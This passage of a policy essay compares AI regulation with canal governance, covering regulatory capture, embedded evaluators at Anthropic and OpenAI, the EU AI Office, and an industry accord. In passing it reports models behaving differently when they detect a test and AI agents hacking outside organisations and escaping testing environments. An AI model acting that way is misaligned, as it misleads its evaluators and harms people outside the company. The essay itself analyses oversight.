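That would change if companies needed his approval before they could release a model. Suppose a new model earns a company 20 million dollars a week, and an official can take anything from two to ten weeks to approve it. A quick decision could be worth 160 million dollars to the company, and the official could profit from keeping the timing unpredictable. A fixed deadline, with published reasons for any extension, would remove most of the opportunity. So far US officials have no approval to sell, because the government examines models before release only under a voluntary scheme,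 which Trump ordered in June 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

AI companies also have far more money and expertise than any farmer. Their nearest parallel on the canals is the landlords of Chishtian, whose bribes were small compared with what they gained. But an AI company may not need to pay an official anything. Regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves those it regulates instead of the public, can happen because the regulator hears mostly from the industry and comes to see problems as the industry does.

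*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is especially likely where technology changes fast, companies know much more than their regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. All three conditions are true of AI. The paper also warns that companies often promote standards that match what they already do, knowing that competitors with less money will struggle to comply.

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), a study of regulatory capture cited in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026). The experts most often described companies influencing which issues policymakers took up. They also mentioned direct advocacy, influence over academics and control of information. These informed opinions describe how companies influence policy but don't measure how much they do. Firmer evidence comes from outside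 AI. Jason and Susan Yackee found in 2006 that US agencies changed their draft rules to suit comments from businesses more than those from anyone else.

A large public can lose to a few companies even when it has more at stake. Suppose a safety rule would cost each of five companies a billion dollars and save each of 300 million people 30 dollars. The public would gain 9 billion dollars and the companies would lose 5 billion. But each company could afford a large legal team to fight the rule, while hardly anyone would give up an afternoon to save 30 dollars.

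So Wade's account of extortion applies less well to AI regulators than the rival account of influential irrigators does. The critic is right that canal officials and AI regulators have different things to sell. The comparison still has some use, because the landlords' influence also depended on officials whose work nobody could easily check.

### Deciding what to test

Just as a patroller chose which gate to visit first and how far to open it, an AI evaluator chooses which dangerous behaviours to look for, how hard to try to provoke them, and what counts as a pass. Few outsiders can tell a thorough test from a gentle one. The accord leaves the evaluator's choices open. According to Business Standard, it names no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, so two companies could both pass their audits after tests that had almost nothing in common.

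AI evaluators also have to deal with models that can behave differently when they detect a test, whereas water in a canal flows the same whether or not anyone reads the gauge. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier joint work with OpenAI that demonstrated this effect. The farmer who flooded his field before Hashim Ali's visit knew what he was doing, but when a model behaves differently under test, the AI company's managers may be as badly misled as the inspector.

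An evaluator has less discretion when it must test a definite claim. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify what developers say about the safety of their models. Apollo is examining four claims at OpenAI: that training did not encourage models to work covertly against their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that it has not happened in internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

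Like the official size of an outlet in Chishtian, a written claim gives readers something to compare with the evidence. But if the company helps choose the claims, it can leave out the one most likely to be false.

The AI Office has to decide whom to investigate and how far to go. A Commission official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers. That may be sensible while the rules are new, but outsiders can't tell whether the office is being patient or is reluctant to act. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from November in which several civil society groups asked EU leaders to follow up information requests with the full range of powers, including fines and removal from the market. The newsletter's publisher, the Future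 of Life Institute, itself campaigns on AI risks. If the AI Office published a deadline for each stage of an investigation, the groups could at least see when it had missed one.

### Facts that only the company has

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered safety, security and outside evaluations, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Companies can be fined for incorrect or misleading answers.

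This gives the AI Office more power than an irrigation engineer had when he asked his patroller why a channel was dry. However, the threat of a fine deters false answers only if somebody can detect them. The November open letter complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. It asked the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, such as those about how much computing power a company uses. The Commission added 38 people to the AI Office in the summer, which is few for checking companies of this size.

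The Commission's questions show that it still depends on AI companies for information. After OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents hacked outside organisations, it asked the two companies how many such incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor. A regulator that monitored AI systems itself would have known at least some of the answers.

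Evaluators who work with a company's consent can learn more than ordinary outsiders, but they have to accept its conditions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and much unpublished information. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public report that included only the unpublished facts each company had agreed to release.

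METR's newer arrangement with Anthropic is stronger. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR employees have desks at the company and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data or confidential exchanges with lawyers, and normally cannot see the design of the models. Anthropic has no veto over what they publish, but it can demand the removal of passages in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts go too far.

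Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. One important difference is that METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, while a bank cannot tell its examiners to leave.

OpenAI's terms are narrower. Six people from Apollo will work there for four months, with access to agreed material. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of what it may publish. OpenAI can request cuts to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

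Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If Apollo finds the gap in the system's records, it can report the gap. If it finds no record and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and that this limits its conclusions, but it cannot tell readers about the shutdown. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and praises the choice of evaluators, but argues that the pilot provides less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

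| Overseer | Who chooses it | What it can see | What it can do with its findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | The law gives it the task | Documents it demands, and models it evaluates itself | Order corrections and impose fines |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Nearly everything Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Publish them, with cuts only in agreed categories |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | Agreed models, data and records for four months | Publish two reports, with limits on what employees have said |
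| Outside auditor under the accord | Each company | Not specified | Report to a committee of the company's board |

Even an evaluator with good access depends on employees who are willing to talk, much as Korean canal staff relied on farmers' complaints. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and the public evidence does not settle it. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, the evaluators will learn less from OpenAI's staff than their formal access suggests.

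The Commission has opened a confidential reporting tool for people who work in the industry. Employees can use it to reach the Commission without going through their managers or the evaluators those managers have chosen.

### Directors who did not stay

Political control of appointments has been most visible at CAISI. The Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to run it, but replaced him with Chris Fall while Burns was still joining (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). Fall took over in April 2026 and resigned in July (Axios, *Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026). The head of the government's standards institute then became acting director (MeriTalk, *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*).

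Nothing suggests that anyone paid for the post, so the case resembles the market in postings only in how short the stay was. But a short stay can still do some of the damage it did on the canals, because a director who leaves after three months has no time to develop new tests, hire people to run them and learn whether they work.

It is also unclear from the public facts what the change of director implies about the industry's influence. Replacing a former employee of two leading labs might protect CAISI from capture, or it might show that its director needs the White House's approval more than technical knowledge.

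Control over what a regulator publishes matters as much as control over who holds its posts. In June Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test results (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). The letter shows that he was concerned, but it doesn't prove that anyone gave the order. If someone did, CAISI could keep testing models while the public lost its means of judging either the companies or CAISI.

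The AI Office faces political pressure from abroad. Soares writes that after the EU announced an 890 million euro fine on Google under a separate competition law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would face serious consequences. There is no evidence that this has changed any decision under the AI Act. But a company that cannot influence officials in Brussels may still persuade its own government to threaten their superiors, much as a landowner could go to his legislator about a canal engineer.

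One response is to protect overseers from dismissal. After California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill, an article on the legal website Lawfare proposed shielding the people in charge of safety inside AI companies, using independent government agencies as a model. Fixed terms and published reasons for any removal would suit a public regulator too, and would address the weakness in India's transfer rules that let ministers sell posts.

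But the canals give little reason to shut politicians out altogether, because a legislator who needed votes could also press an engineer to send water to the tail. In November 2026 Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of concerns about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys that Uuk cites from the *Financial Times*. California's attorney general, who is also elected, sued OpenAI the same month. It would make sense to protect individual officials from dismissal but let elected politicians decide what those officials must do.

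### Who pays, now and later

CNBC quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asking who will pay evaluators. Fees from farmers gave Korean canal staff a reason to serve farmers well. Fees from AI companies would likewise give evaluators a reason to serve the companies, but an evaluator's job is to protect the public from what those companies do.

METR avoids this by accepting no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. A company that dislikes one of its reports cannot cut its pay, but could refuse access the next time. METR has also assessed models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the developers' involvement, because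 anyone can obtain those models. It could not do the same with the unreleased models that worry people most.

Commercial auditors would be more exposed to pressure from the companies they audit. Suppose an auditor has five clients who each pay 4 million dollars a year. If it wrote a harsh report, it could lose a fifth of its income when the client moved to a more lenient rival. If the state collected the same 20 million dollars as a compulsory levy and assigned the auditors itself, the companies would still pay, but none could punish an auditor by leaving. Enrolment and public complaints, as proposed in AB 1405, would help expose bad auditors, but auditors would still have a reason to please their clients.

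*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that traditional regulation is not enough and proposes a private system with safeguards against corruption and excessive rules. The canals offer some support for the paper's distrust of officials, but much less for the idea that private firms would do better in their place, since Andhra Pradesh's contractors shared in the corruption.

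Auditors and officials may also think about their next job. Suppose an evaluator earns 200,000 dollars a year and could earn 700,000 at an AI company, an extra 1.5 million over three years. If a harsh report cut his chance of an offer from 30 to 10 per cent, it would cost him 300,000 dollars on average, which is more than his annual salary. He would have this incentive to soften the report even if nobody at the company offered him anything or mentioned a job.

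OpenAI's terms for its assessors include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cool-off periods. A cool-off period makes a future job at the company less valuable, but an assessor might still think it worth having. Banning moves to the company altogether would have a drawback too, because much of the expertise that assessors need is inside the companies. Andhra Pradesh's practice of keeping patrollers away from their native villages had a similar drawback.

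A company can also buy its evaluator. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than 5 billion dollars and that Goodfire refused. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire is independent. But its findings at OpenAI are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

### Who is at the tail

The tail-enders are harder to identify for AI than on a canal. The clearest victims so far are organisations that AI agents have broken into. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents using its models had compromised Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Anthropic then said that its models had hacked three other organisations during tests. These organisations had no say in how the companies ran their tests, just as tail-end farmers have no say in how far somebody opens a gate upstream.

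A tail-end farmer knows by the end of the season that his crop has failed, and he can complain before the next one. Most of the people an AI regulator protects would notice nothing until it was too late. The EU's rules cover risks such as chemical and biological attacks and loss of control over AI. If a careless company raised everyone's yearly risk of dying in such a disaster from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, nobody would feel any different.

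The comparison with canals is weakest on complaints. An AI regulator that waits for them, as many canal operators did, would learn of the worst risks only after a disaster. Inspection therefore matters even more for AI than for canals, where Korean farmers could count on complaints as well as inspection.

Complaints can still help with smaller harms, and the Commission has launched a tool for reporting illegal conduct confidentially. But a complaint achieves little unless the law covers the harm. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacking, and that it was uncertain whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. A European organisation hacked by an escaped model may therefore lack even a clear rule to rely on, whereas the growers in Tando Allahyar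 had a clear court order but could not get it enforced.

A state can sometimes find out more through the courts than a complainant could. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" at OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. His allegations have not been proved, but a lawsuit normally lets the state demand documents from the company.

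Anthropic is also in early discussions with Hugging Face about joining its evaluators. If they agree, a victim of one company's agents will help check another company's models. This is the closest arrangement so far to Ostrom's monitors, who are themselves harmed when monitoring fails. But Hugging Face is an AI business, and it may not want the same things from Anthropic as the public would.

### Six companies and their accord

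Under the accord, the six companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. These meetings could grow into something like the village councils on the Kurnool-Cuddapah Canal, because AI companies have a problem similar to that of farmers who would wait their turn if they trusted the others to wait. An article on Lawfare argues that competition leads each lab to sacrifice some safety, and will continue to until the labs can coordinate without breaking antitrust law. A company willing to test a model for another two months may release it now because it expects a rival to release one next week.

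There are few leading AI companies and they watch one another closely, which favours cooperation. If evaluators with good access reported that every company was keeping to the agreed tests, each would have less reason to hurry. Common irrigators reassured farmers in a similar way.

The village councils could also fine people, whereas the accord has no penalties. In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal policy. It reports to the president and his chief of staff, and El Cronista found nothing that gave it a role in enforcing the accord. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House's task force adopted its charter in the middle of the month. Crowell & Moring expect it to report within 120 days and to consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups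 as well as companies. Being consulted does not give these groups a vote on the standards.

The bigger problem is that everyone who signed for the industry is in the position of a farmer at the head of the canal. The companies have good reason to protect one another from a reckless competitor, whose mistakes could bring regulation on them all, but less reason to prevent harms that fall entirely on outsiders. Like the common irrigators who blocked other villages' outlets, the six companies could keep their promises to one another while setting standards that burden smaller competitors or leave the public unprotected.

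As it stands, the accord looks more like an association of head-enders than farmers' self-government. In Pakistan's Punjab, farmer control hurt farmers at the tail most where large landowners were at the head. A sceptic can fairly cite Wade to argue against trusting officials, but Punjab's experience is a reason not to give the officials' job to the strongest users.

*Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, in Lawfare, proposes something between the two, a supervised self-regulatory body like those that oversee American stockbrokers. It argues that this would replace opaque lobbying with a public process in which the government and outside parties have a formal role. Unlike the accord, the body would have compulsory membership and powers set by law. It could also reserve seats for people outside the industry, as Orissa reserved a committee seat for the lower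 part of each area.

The EU already does this on a modest scale. In November, members of the AI Act's Advisory Forum elected one co-chair to represent commercial views and another to represent non-commercial ones. But the forum only advises, and the water users' associations in Haryana showed that a seat on a body that controls nothing is of little use.

Tail-end farmers in Nepal had bargaining power because farmers at the head needed their labour. AI companies also need things from the public, including land and electricity for data centres. A town that can refuse a data centre has some bargaining power, but it will probably use it to ask for lower electricity bills or less noise. To get safer models, voters would have to make their consent depend on test results that someone outside the companies had checked.
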